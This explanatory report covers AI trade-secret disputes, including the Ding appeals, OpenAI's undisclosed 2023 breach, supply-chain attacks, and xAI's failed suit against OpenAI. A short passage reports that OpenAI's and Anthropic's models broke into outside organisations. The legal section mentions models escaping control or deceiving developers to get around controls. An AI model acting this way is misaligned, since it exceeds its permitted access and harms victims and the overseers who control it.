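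China's commerce ministry objected the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### Both sides appeal

MLex reported on 19 October that Ding is appealing his theft convictions. ABC News reported a day later that the Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling.

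Prosecutors normally cannot appeal an acquittal, but they can when a judge acquits after a jury has convicted, because winning the appeal restores the jury's verdict without a second trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* misleadingly calls the standard for such an appeal demanding, when the demanding test is the one for granting the acquittal. The appeal judges owe Chhabria's view of the evidence no special deference and will decide for themselves whether any rational jury could have convicted. If they restore the espionage verdicts, Ding will face a new sentencing, with up to 15 years on each of the seven counts.

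## What have outside intruders taken, from the 2023 OpenAI breach onward?

Outside intruders have taken details of OpenAI's technology from staff discussions, credentials from OpenAI's code repositories and, apparently, some source code from the French developer Mistral. Neither company has reported that an intruder copied a model's weights. The OpenAI breach of early 2023 matters most for trade secrets, because it is the only one in which an outsider reportedly took details of how a leading company designs its AI. The evidence for it is much weaker than in Linwei Ding's case, where the trial produced file counts, dates and sworn testimony. The fullest account of the breach comes from two people who spoke anonymously to The New York Times.

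### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the Times report. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

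Such discussions can still be valuable, because researchers may describe training methods that a copy of the weights would not reveal. But neither OpenAI nor the Times has said which details the hacker took, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them would legally qualify as a trade secret.

The Times also did not report how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted, when OpenAI noticed or what happened to the material. The time OpenAI took to detect the breach therefore can't be compared with the 587 days in Ding's case.

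OpenAI has confirmed that something went wrong, but not what the hacker took. In an email quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, a spokesperson said that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees in 2023. The public still depends on the two anonymous sources for what was taken and for the claim that the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

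### Why OpenAI did not disclose it

OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public learned of it about 15 months later, when The New York Times broke the story on 4 July 2024 (Reuters, *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*, 2024).

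According to the two sources, the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, since they thought the intruder was a private person with "no known ties" to any foreign state.

The hacker took details of OpenAI's research, and research is often an AI company's most valuable information. The breach was therefore more serious than the absence of customer data suggests. That absence is still a good reason not to send customers a warning, since they could have done nothing about the breach.

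The judgement about the hacker's identity is harder to assess because OpenAI has published no evidence for it. "No known ties" to a government may only mean that the company found none. OpenAI made the judgement without help from the FBI, which can demand records from internet providers and compare an intrusion with others it is investigating. Even if the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, such a person can sell stolen information to a foreign government or post it online.

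Some employees feared that China or another adversary could steal OpenAI's technology in the same way. The Times called these fears "not unreasonable" and pointed to June 2024 testimony by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about Chinese hackers who had used Microsoft's systems to attack US government networks. But neither the Times nor OpenAI has produced evidence linking China to this breach.

The Times found little evidence in 2024 that the AI of that time was a significant national security risk. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that someone else owning her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, though it might "accelerate something for a bad actor" later. Her answer concerned the danger to society from 2024 models, so it has little bearing on the commercial damage from lost secrets or on a theft from a company with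 much more capable models.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known internal critic of OpenAI's security, worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He gave his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

He said he wrote an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and managers, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders were unhappy with him. Human resources gave him an official warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about espionage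 by the Chinese Communist Party.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They cited one person with knowledge of the situation, and it was unclear what the two men had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a planned computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this was sensitive, because the company had publicly announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team. By his account, the company also complained that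 he had not been forthcoming during its investigation and had discussed government involvement in AGI with outsiders.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree most directly about the memo's role in his firing. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI explicitly told him that it was firing him over the leak, rather than warning him again, because of its earlier warning about the memo. OpenAI did not respond to the newsletter Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

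Aschenbrenner's account and OpenAI's denial cannot both be entirely right. Aschenbrenner has first-hand knowledge, but he had an obvious interest in presenting himself as a whistleblower. His account is detailed and includes unflattering facts, such as that he forgot whom he had sent the document to. OpenAI's denial is one sentence long and does not address the warning. That makes his version somewhat more persuasive, but settling the matter would require the warning itself or testimony from the people who dismissed him.

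It is also unclear which incident led Aschenbrenner to contact the board. The Times wrote that he had alluded to the forum breach in the podcast. But Patel said in the interview that Aschenbrenner had joined OpenAI when the superalignment team had just started, and the company announced that team in July 2023, months after the breach. Aschenbrenner also said he left just short of his equity "cliff", the date when an employee's first shares vest. That is usually after a year, so he had probably joined in spring 2023 at the earliest. The incident he described came a few weeks after he wrote a memo at OpenAI, so it could hardly have been the breach in early 2023.

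He may have meant the date he learned of the breach. If not, there was a second serious incident in 2023 that OpenAI has not disclosed. It is unclear from Patel's transcript which is true. A correction there withdraws an earlier link to the wrong incident but does not identify the right one.

### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the 2023 breach. Federal trade-secret law does not require victims to report a theft. California's data-breach law requires companies to notify people when a thief takes personal information such as their Social Security numbers, and there is no sign that the forum contained such information. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but the breach happened months before that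 rule, and OpenAI was not a listed company.

California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

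| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Theft of code, designs or know-how | Not listed | Not listed |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
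| Public access | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the freedom of information law |

Neither law would have required OpenAI to report the 2023 breach, because the hacker took details from discussions, not weights, and nobody was hurt. Because of the injury condition, neither state would require a company to report even the theft of a leading model's complete weights if the intruder only stored them.

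A developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include loss of property. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property, from a single incident in which an AI model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Both laws count intangible property, which seems to include trade secrets. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

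A theft of secrets worth more than $1 billion might be reportable if a model acting on its own carried it out, but not if a person did. The model's developer would have to report the theft, not the company that lost the secrets.

The first version of New York's act counted theft of, or unauthorised access to, a model's weights as a "safety incident" if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The rewritten act, *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses California's narrower definition.

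The harm companies would suffer from publicity is a weak reason to keep the definition narrow, because both states keep incident reports confidential. From 2028, New York's new office will publish only anonymised totals. A confidential report of stolen weights would be a small burden on a developer, and the state would learn of the theft before anyone used the model to cause harm. The New York office has the power to add reporting requirements, and would have to use it to cover these thefts.

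The two laws are stronger on prevention. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. This requirement does not cover chip designs, training methods or staff discussions.

SB 53 also bears on Aschenbrenner's case because it bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who tells a manager or a government authority about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. A memo arguing that hackers could steal the weights of a dangerous model, or that the company was ignoring its own published framework, might be protected, though one about lost research ideas probably would not be.

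### Intrusions disclosed since 2023

Since the OpenAI breach, AI developers and their suppliers have disclosed several intrusions, most of which involved credentials, customer data or source code.

| Disclosed | Company | What the intruder took | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, by the press | OpenAI | Details from staff discussions in 2023 | Technical know-how |
| May 2024 | Hugging Face | Possibly some of the keys and passwords that customers had stored there | Credentials |
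| November 2025 | Mixpanel, a supplier to OpenAI | Names, email addresses and other account details | Customer data |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Limited credentials from code repositories | Credentials |
| May 2026 | Mistral | Data outside its core code, according to Mistral | Apparently source code |
| May 2026 | GitHub, a supplier to many developers | About 3,800 internal code repositories | Source code |

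Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced on 31 May 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running applications. It suspected that the intruder had reached some of the "secrets" stored there, which are keys and passwords that let applications connect to other services, not trade secrets. The company said it had reported the incident to law enforcement, which OpenAI had not done after its 2023 breach.

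In November 2025 OpenAI told its API customers that an attacker had copied a dataset from Mixpanel, a company that analysed web traffic for OpenAI. The dataset contained some customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. The attacker had not entered OpenAI's own systems, and the data contained no technical information about its models.

### Credentials from OpenAI's repositories

In May 2026 attackers reached OpenAI and Mistral through the same open-source software package, in what security specialists call a supply-chain attack. Programmers download thousands of these packages, often automatically, so someone who slips malicious code into a popular one can reach every company that installs the new version.

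A criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with TanStack, a collection of tools for building user interfaces. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that it is downloaded more than 177 million times a week. The malicious version searched programmers' machines for passwords, cloud-service keys and other credentials.

Malware from the TanStack npm supply chain attack infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers used the employees' access to get into some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI said they took only "limited credential material" and no code, and that it found no evidence of harm to its intellectual property or customer data. The company hired an outside forensics firm for the investigation, but the conclusion is OpenAI's own.

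The credentials mattered because the repositories also held OpenAI's signing certificates, which computers use to check that an application comes from the company. Someone with a certificate might be able to disguise malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates, found no sign of misuse and told Mac users to update their applications by 12 June.

After an earlier attack through another open-source package, Axios, OpenAI had begun setting employees' machines to reject very recently published packages, since people often discover malicious versions within hours. The two infected devices did not yet have these settings, which might have prevented the infection.

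Attackers who reach internal repositories with an employee's access are close to trade secrets. The malware in this case was built to collect credentials, and OpenAI says it caught the activity before anyone used those credentials to go further.

### Source code from Mistral and GitHub

The attack went further at Mistral, though it is less clear what the attackers took. Mistral (2026) said in a notice on 12 May that the attack had led to malicious versions of its own software packages, which customers use to connect to its models. These were online for about three hours. Mistral traced the problem to one developer's device and said that its "global infrastructure" was unaffected.

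A forum account linked to TeamPCP then offered Mistral's code for sale, advertising about five gigabytes of files connected with training and running AI models. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reported the listing but found no public evidence at the time that the files were genuine. The sellers threatened to release everything for free if no one bought it.

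Mistral later confirmed that the attackers had compromised a system it uses to manage code, but said that the affected data was not part of its core code, TechRadar reported. This implies some loss, but only the sellers, who had every reason to make the files sound valuable, described them as training code. The distinction matters because Mistral lets anyone download the weights of many of its models, so the training code and methods are most of what remains secret about those models.

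On 17 September another advertisement for Mistral's source code appeared on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, reported the next day that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the code on sale looked much like the material from May. If it is the same material, one theft produced two news stories, and a count based on sellers' advertisements would include it twice.

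TeamPCP also breached GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where many software companies, including OpenAI, keep code. On 19 and 20 May, GitHub confirmed that the group had infected an employee's device through a malicious code-editor add-on and copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to the security company Sophos. The group reportedly asked for at least $50,000. GitHub said it had no evidence that the breach affected customer information stored outside its internal repositories, The Hacker News (2026) reported. That information includes customers' own repositories, so GitHub's statement gives no reason to think that TeamPCP obtained AI developers' code this way.

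In September, researchers from the cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's private code on GitHub. They used Anthropic's model Claude, according to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (2026). International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they did so as part of security testing, so this was not a theft. But it shows that an outsider could reach OpenAI's code four months after the TanStack attack.

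OpenAI and Mistral published statements within days of the May attack, but OpenAI never announced the 2023 breach. The companies may have become more open, but they also had a practical reason to speak, because OpenAI needed Mac users to install an update and Mistral needed customers to remove malicious packages. When someone steals only a company's know-how, customers have nothing to fix, so such thefts are probably less likely to become public.

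### Break-ins by AI models

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Mousicos (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, wrote that Anthropic then reported that its models had breached three outside organisations. Young (2026), in *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*, instead wrote of three models.

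A break-in does not by itself show that any information left the victim's systems, and neither disclosure is evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic acquired another company's secrets. Civil trade-secret liability depends largely on what a person knew, so it would be hard to establish for a theft that no person had planned. Under SB 53, a developer would have to report a break-in of this kind only if it caused death, injury or catastrophic losses, or if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

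## What did xAI's engineers take, and why did its suit against OpenAI fail?

xAI accuses one former engineer, Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire code base to a personal account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code to a personal device. Both resigned in the summer of 2025 to join OpenAI, though Li never started there. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed because Judge Rita Lin found nothing in it to suggest that OpenAI had asked for the material, knowingly received it or used it. Her decision does not settle whether the two engineers took trade secrets.

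### The case against Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok, the company's chatbot, and had access to every layer of its technology. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August 2025, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, resigned on 28 July and left on 1 August. He was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August.

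xAI stresses that Li had just sold about $7 million of its shares. The company had arranged for buyers to take $4.7 million worth in June and another $2.2 million worth in July, and he received the second payment on the day of the alleged copying. The sales are weak evidence of theft, since an engineer planning a lawful move would also want to turn shares in a private company into cash first.

xAI alleged that Li tried to conceal the copying by renaming and compressing the files before uploading them, then deleting his browser history and system logs. On his last day he signed a certificate that he had searched for and returned all of the company's material. xAI found the upload on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of logs from security software that looks for exfiltration. Detection took 587 days in Linwei Ding's case. But xAI had already let Li leave ten days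 earlier, relying on his signed certificate much as Google had relied on Ding's affidavit.

On 14 and 15 August, Li met xAI's representatives with his criminal defence lawyer present. According to xAI, he admitted in person and in a handwritten statement that he had deliberately taken files and tried to hide it. In one passage of the complaint, xAI calls this an admission that he misappropriated trade secrets, but in its fuller description of the meetings, Li admits only to taking "xAI's files", which need not have contained trade secrets. Li has since denied wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

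How much Li took is also uncertain. In its August complaint, xAI alleged that he took files and "cutting-edge AI technologies" superior to those in ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that by a hearing on 2 September, xAI was accusing him of stealing the "entire code base". Li had signed an agreement on 18 August to let investigators search his devices and accounts, but xAI said he did not provide the password to the account that held the files. He had changed it on 11 August, after receiving xAI's demand letter, and his lawyer said Li could not remember the new one. xAI therefore sued without having seen inside the main account.

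### The restraining order and the criminal inquiry

The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, car, hotel room and person, and seized three phones and several computers. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of posts by the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler, reports this, citing Li's court filings. The authorities told Li he was the subject of a federal criminal investigation.

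On 2 September Judge Lin issued a temporary restraining order against Li. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required him to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. The ban on work was based on the files and not merely on what Li knew, as federal law requires.

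Lin found that xAI had produced enough evidence for a temporary order, but she did not decide whether Li had stolen anything. Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that Lin would issue such an order.

The lawyer's main concern was the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. If Li listed the devices and accounts where he had stored xAI's data, he would be telling prosecutors where to look and admitting that he had possessed it. On 9 September Lin ruled that Li had to sit for questioning under oath but could refuse to answer individual questions. In a civil suit, the court may hold his silence against him, which a criminal jury may not do. If he stays silent, xAI also loses testimony from the person most likely to know whether anyone else received the files.

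As of June 2026 xAI was still suing Li, and Reuters' report that month mentioned no criminal charge.

Tishler argues that the restraining order later hurt xAI. She writes that OpenAI revoked Li's job offer after the order, and that an engineer who never worked at OpenAI could not have used xAI's code there. But in her earlier post on OpenAI's answer to the suit, she dated the revocation to shortly after 1 August. Li was due to start on 19 August, two weeks before the order, and did not, so the order was probably not what first kept him from working at OpenAI.

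### Eight departures

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It claimed that OpenAI had orchestrated the departures of eight engineers and executives in order to obtain its secrets. These included Grok's source code and training methods, and plans for building, powering and cooling data centres. Most of what follows comes from Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), which reported Lin's first ruling, and from OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025).

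| Former xAI employees | What xAI alleged | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | Uploaded the code base to a personal account | He never worked at OpenAI, and xAI alleged no transfer of the code to it |
| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code and other internal material to a personal device | By xAI's account he deleted the code before starting at OpenAI |
| Two employees | Kept work chats on personal devices and shared the information with a third party | The third party is unidentified |
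| A senior finance executive | Refused to certify that he had returned xAI's material | Any claim that he took something |
| One employee | Tried to open an xAI document on data-centre optimisation after starting at OpenAI | The attempt failed |
| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | Any claim that they took something |

The case against Fraiture most resembles the one against Li. xAI alleged that on 31 July, after accepting OpenAI's offer, he used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-transfer feature, to copy source code from his work laptop. It also alleged that he had a recording of a meeting where Musk discussed the company's plans and contracts. He kept the code for at least a few weeks and deleted it during his garden leave, a notice period in which xAI still employed him but he did not work. He started at OpenAI on 2 September.

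The evidence about Li and Fraiture differs. xAI says Li confessed in writing, but the claims about Fraiture are allegations. OpenAI's lawyers repeated them as allegations and did not report that he had admitted them. Courthouse News Service wrote that the two employees who kept chats had "admitted" it, but it was describing a ruling on xAI's own allegations, so that admission may also rest on xAI's word.

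xAI's case against the finance executive is the weakest of those in which it alleged any misconduct. xAI said he had called its data-centre operations its "secret sauce" and that he now had a similar job at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that in the passage xAI quoted he was talking about the data-centre team, whose members OpenAI was free to hire. His refusal to sign the certificate also does little to prove that he took files, since Li signed one, falsely by xAI's account.

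Lin wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple" of the former employees. But OpenAI was the only defendant.

### What makes a new employer liable

Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 and gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. Since hiring an engineer who took secrets is not itself misappropriation, xAI had to allege facts suggesting that OpenAI acquired the secrets, used them or induced the taking, or that an employee used them in their work at OpenAI.

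The last of these routes failed quickly because Li was never OpenAI's employee, and xAI had itself claimed that Fraiture deleted the code, which made it hard to argue that he used it at work afterwards.

To support its claim that OpenAI acquired its trade secrets, xAI alleged that on 13 July, while OpenAI was recruiting Li, he gave the company a presentation containing confidential information. xAI did not identify the trade secrets in the presentation or who had seen it. OpenAI said the evidence would show that the presentation never took place.

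xAI's remaining argument was inducement, which it supported mostly with timing. The same OpenAI recruiter had exchanged messages with both Li and Fraiture on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time of the alleged copying. xAI believed the recruiter had sent Li a link to a cloud storage location the day before his upload. OpenAI offered Li the job on 28 July, three days after the upload.

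This sequence is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks. xAI alleged that Li uploaded the code to his own account, not to OpenAI's link, and OpenAI produced screenshots to show that the link led to a packet about employee benefits. The upload could have earned Li his job offer only if someone at OpenAI knew about it, and xAI alleged no facts showing that anyone did. Recruiters talk to candidates in the weeks before they resign, which is also when a dishonest employee would copy files, so one would expect the two to overlap whether or not OpenAI encouraged the theft.

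xAI also pointed to the large pay packages that OpenAI offered. But xAI had itself offered both engineers millions of dollars in cash and shares, so high pay needs no sinister explanation in this market.

Some accounts attribute stronger claims to xAI. In a post on the October 2025 version of the complaint, Tishler wrote that xAI accused Li of opening his accounts from OpenAI's network, and OpenAI of learning about it while he was settling in. That conflicts with the fact that Li never started work there. In her later post on the ruling, she wrote that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received any of the secrets or built them into its systems. Lin's order, which is the more reliable source, describes the complaint the same way.

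In an earlier case, in July 2025, Lin allowed the freight company Flexport to proceed against a competitor, Freightmate AI, over a former employee. According to OpenAI's summary, Flexport alleged that the employee still had the stolen code and that Freightmate was using it and had launched similar products at "incredible" speed. xAI alleged nothing comparable about Fraiture's work at OpenAI.

xAI had also accused OpenAI of unfair competition for poaching its staff. In a tentative ruling before the February decision, Lin wrote that the poaching claims all concerned the acquisition of secrets and gave no other reason why the hiring was anticompetitive, LexisNexis reported. If the trade-secret claim failed, this one had nothing left to stand on.

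### The second attempt

xAI asked for six months to investigate before it refiled, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused. She held that xAI should have investigated the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's March complaint was narrower and focused on Li's alleged presentation. In it, xAI also proposed a motive for OpenAI. xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025, and it said OpenAI knew that the forthcoming ChatGPT update "could not compete" on complex reasoning. xAI also said OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and in other techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Li understood these techniques, and xAI alleged that OpenAI asked him about his work to get Grok's secrets.

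Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she found it "routine" in hiring to ask a candidate about past projects and work out where he would fit best. She reasoned that if such questions could support a claim of inducement, employers would risk liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". She also found no facts showing that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

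The motive adds little to xAI's case. Every AI company wants to know how its rivals achieve their best results, and OpenAI could lawfully hire Li for his skill in reinforcement learning. OpenAI would have gone beyond recruitment to inducement if it had asked Li for something he was not free to give, such as code or the exact settings of a training run. xAI identified no such request.

Lin's rule leaves a gap. An interviewer can ask open technical questions and let a candidate disclose a secret without ever requesting it. The candidate has then broken his duty of confidence, but the company is liable only if it knew or should have known that he had. A researcher at a rival laboratory would often recognise unpublished results. To make that argument against OpenAI, however, xAI needed to say what Li disclosed and to whom.

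Lin dismissed the claim with prejudice, which bars xAI from bringing it again, and said further amendment would be "futile". OpenAI called the suit part of a campaign of harassment by Musk, who had lost a $150 billion jury trial against the company four weeks earlier.

### Could xAI have proved use?

xAI's best reply is that proof of use lies inside the rival. It can be reached only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A judge who demands facts about use before discovery therefore asks for evidence that the defendant alone holds. In January 2026 Lin was inclined to postpone discovery until she had considered OpenAI's motion to dismiss, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026).

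Nobody outside OpenAI can see which code its engineers run or which training methods they try, and ChatGPT's answers don't reveal either. By contrast, when a salesman takes a customer list, his old employer soon hears about it from the customers.

Tishler goes further and calls the problem a "black box", because even the companies that build these models cannot fully explain how they work. This seems to be the less important obstacle. A model's weights may never show whose training method shaped them, but engineers also leave code, records of experiments and messages to colleagues. Investigators can compare stolen source code with a rival's without understanding the model. Discovery would probably show in many cases whether a rival used stolen secrets, which supports xAI's complaint that it did not get discovery.

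Courts do accept indirect evidence that a defendant used a trade secret. In 2019 a California court ruled for WeRide, a self-driving car company, against AllRide, a start-up involving two former WeRide executives. WeRide's expert said AllRide could not have independently developed the driving abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after one of the executives left WeRide. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where WeRide's code would need it. In a case brought by the software company Autodesk, the evidence was that a competitor's product had the same bugs as Autodesk's.

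These methods work less well for large AI models. Developers release better models every few months, so a sudden improvement is poor evidence of theft. Several companies may also discover the same training technique independently. A copied bug would still suggest theft, but a rival that takes an idea and writes its own code will not copy the bugs.

xAI's reply is much weaker on inducement. Evidence of what a recruiter told Li and Fraiture would be on the engineers' phones as well as at OpenAI. xAI had described one of the recruiter's Signal messages to Li in its first complaint and had examined some of his devices. In Li's case, Lin had also allowed it in September 2025 to start seeking evidence from third parties "without further delay". Five months later it still could not point to a request for secrets. This is some evidence that nobody made one, though not strong evidence, because Li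 could refuse to answer questions and the FBI had seized many of his devices.

The facts xAI did have also made it unlikely that anyone at OpenAI used its trade secrets. One engineer never started work there, and the other had reportedly deleted the code. The argument for early discovery is strongest when an employee took files, still has them and is working on the same problem for a competitor, and neither man fitted that description.

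A lower bar would also carry risks. If a stolen file and a new job were enough to obtain discovery, a company could search a competitor's development records whenever a dishonest employee moved there, and might learn valuable secrets. Lin had suggested using the controls that courts place on discovery in patent cases, which might reduce that risk. Limited discovery under those controls would be a reasonable compromise in the strongest cases, which did not include xAI's.

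### The appeal

xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), which reported the notice of appeal on 13 July. The company has changed its name since it sued: Musk merged it into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, KQED (2026) reported.

If xAI wins, the case will return to Lin and discovery can go ahead, but xAI will still have to prove that OpenAI did something wrong.

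OpenAI has argued that xAI sued in bad faith, which would allow a court to make xAI pay OpenAI's legal fees. Courts rarely award fees on this ground. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed a fee award because even a meritless trade-secret claim does not prove an improper motive.

The suit against Li is separate, and xAI does not need to show that OpenAI received anything to win it.

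## Which other thefts by employees have reached court?

Besides the Ding and xAI cases, two federal prosecutions and four civil suits over former employees of AI, chip and device companies were made public or moved forward between 2023 and 2026. They concern self-driving software, a phone processor, consumer devices and plans for winning customers. None is about a large language model's weights or training methods. A German court issued the only conviction, against an engineer who took source code from the car-parts supplier Valeo to Nvidia.

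Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are turning to trade-secret suits because they compete fiercely for AI engineers and have few other ways to protect AI technology as intellectual property. A patent, for example, requires a company to publish its method.

### Apple's self-driving code

Weibao Wang left Apple in 2018, but prosecutors did not make the charges against him public until 2023. He had joined in March 2016 as a software engineer on Apple's self-driving project. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (2023), he accepted a job in November 2017 with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company also developing self-driving cars. He gave notice more than four months later, on 3 April 2018, and did not say where he was going, even in his exit interview. His last day was 16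 April.

In May, Apple reviewed the access logs of the project's confidential databases, which about 2,700 employees could use, and saw that Wang had opened large amounts of sensitive material just before he left the company. When agents searched his home on 27 June, he told them he had no plans to travel. At 8:34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou, and he was on a plane before midnight.

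The indictment charges six counts of theft, one for each set of alleged secrets. Five date from April 2018 and cover the system's hardware, architecture and software for tracking and for planning the car's behaviour and motion. The sixth covers the project's entire source code and is dated August 2016, although the copy that agents found in the defendant's home was from around the time he left. Apple therefore needed about 21 months to detect the theft if he first took the code in 2016, or a few weeks if he took everything in April 2018.

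Most of the files were last opened after Wang left Apple, while he worked for the Chinese company's subsidiary. That suggests he consulted them in his new job, but it does not suggest that his employer received them. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

A grand jury indicted Wang in secret on 11 April 2023. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, not counting time when the suspect is a fugitive. The earliest of the April 2018 counts was three days short of that limit. The charges became public on 16 May, when the Justice Department introduced a new unit to protect critical technology from hostile nations, according to Daily Journal's *Former Apple employee accused of trade secret theft flees to China* (2023). The case cannot go to trial unless Wang returns to the United States.

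Another Apple engineer, Xiaolang Zhang, told the company in April 2018 that he planned to join the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Fortune (2022) reported that Apple's security team found he had moved 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's laptop, and that cameras had recorded him taking circuit boards and a server from the self-driving lab. Agents arrested Zhang, and he pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets.

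### Google's phone processors

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, a former Google hardware engineer, her sister Soroor, a former Google intern, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Khosravi worked for another technology company and had applied to Google several times without success. All three are Iranian nationals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). The Google secrets concern Tensor, the processor in Pixel phones, rather than the TPUs in Linwei Ding's case.

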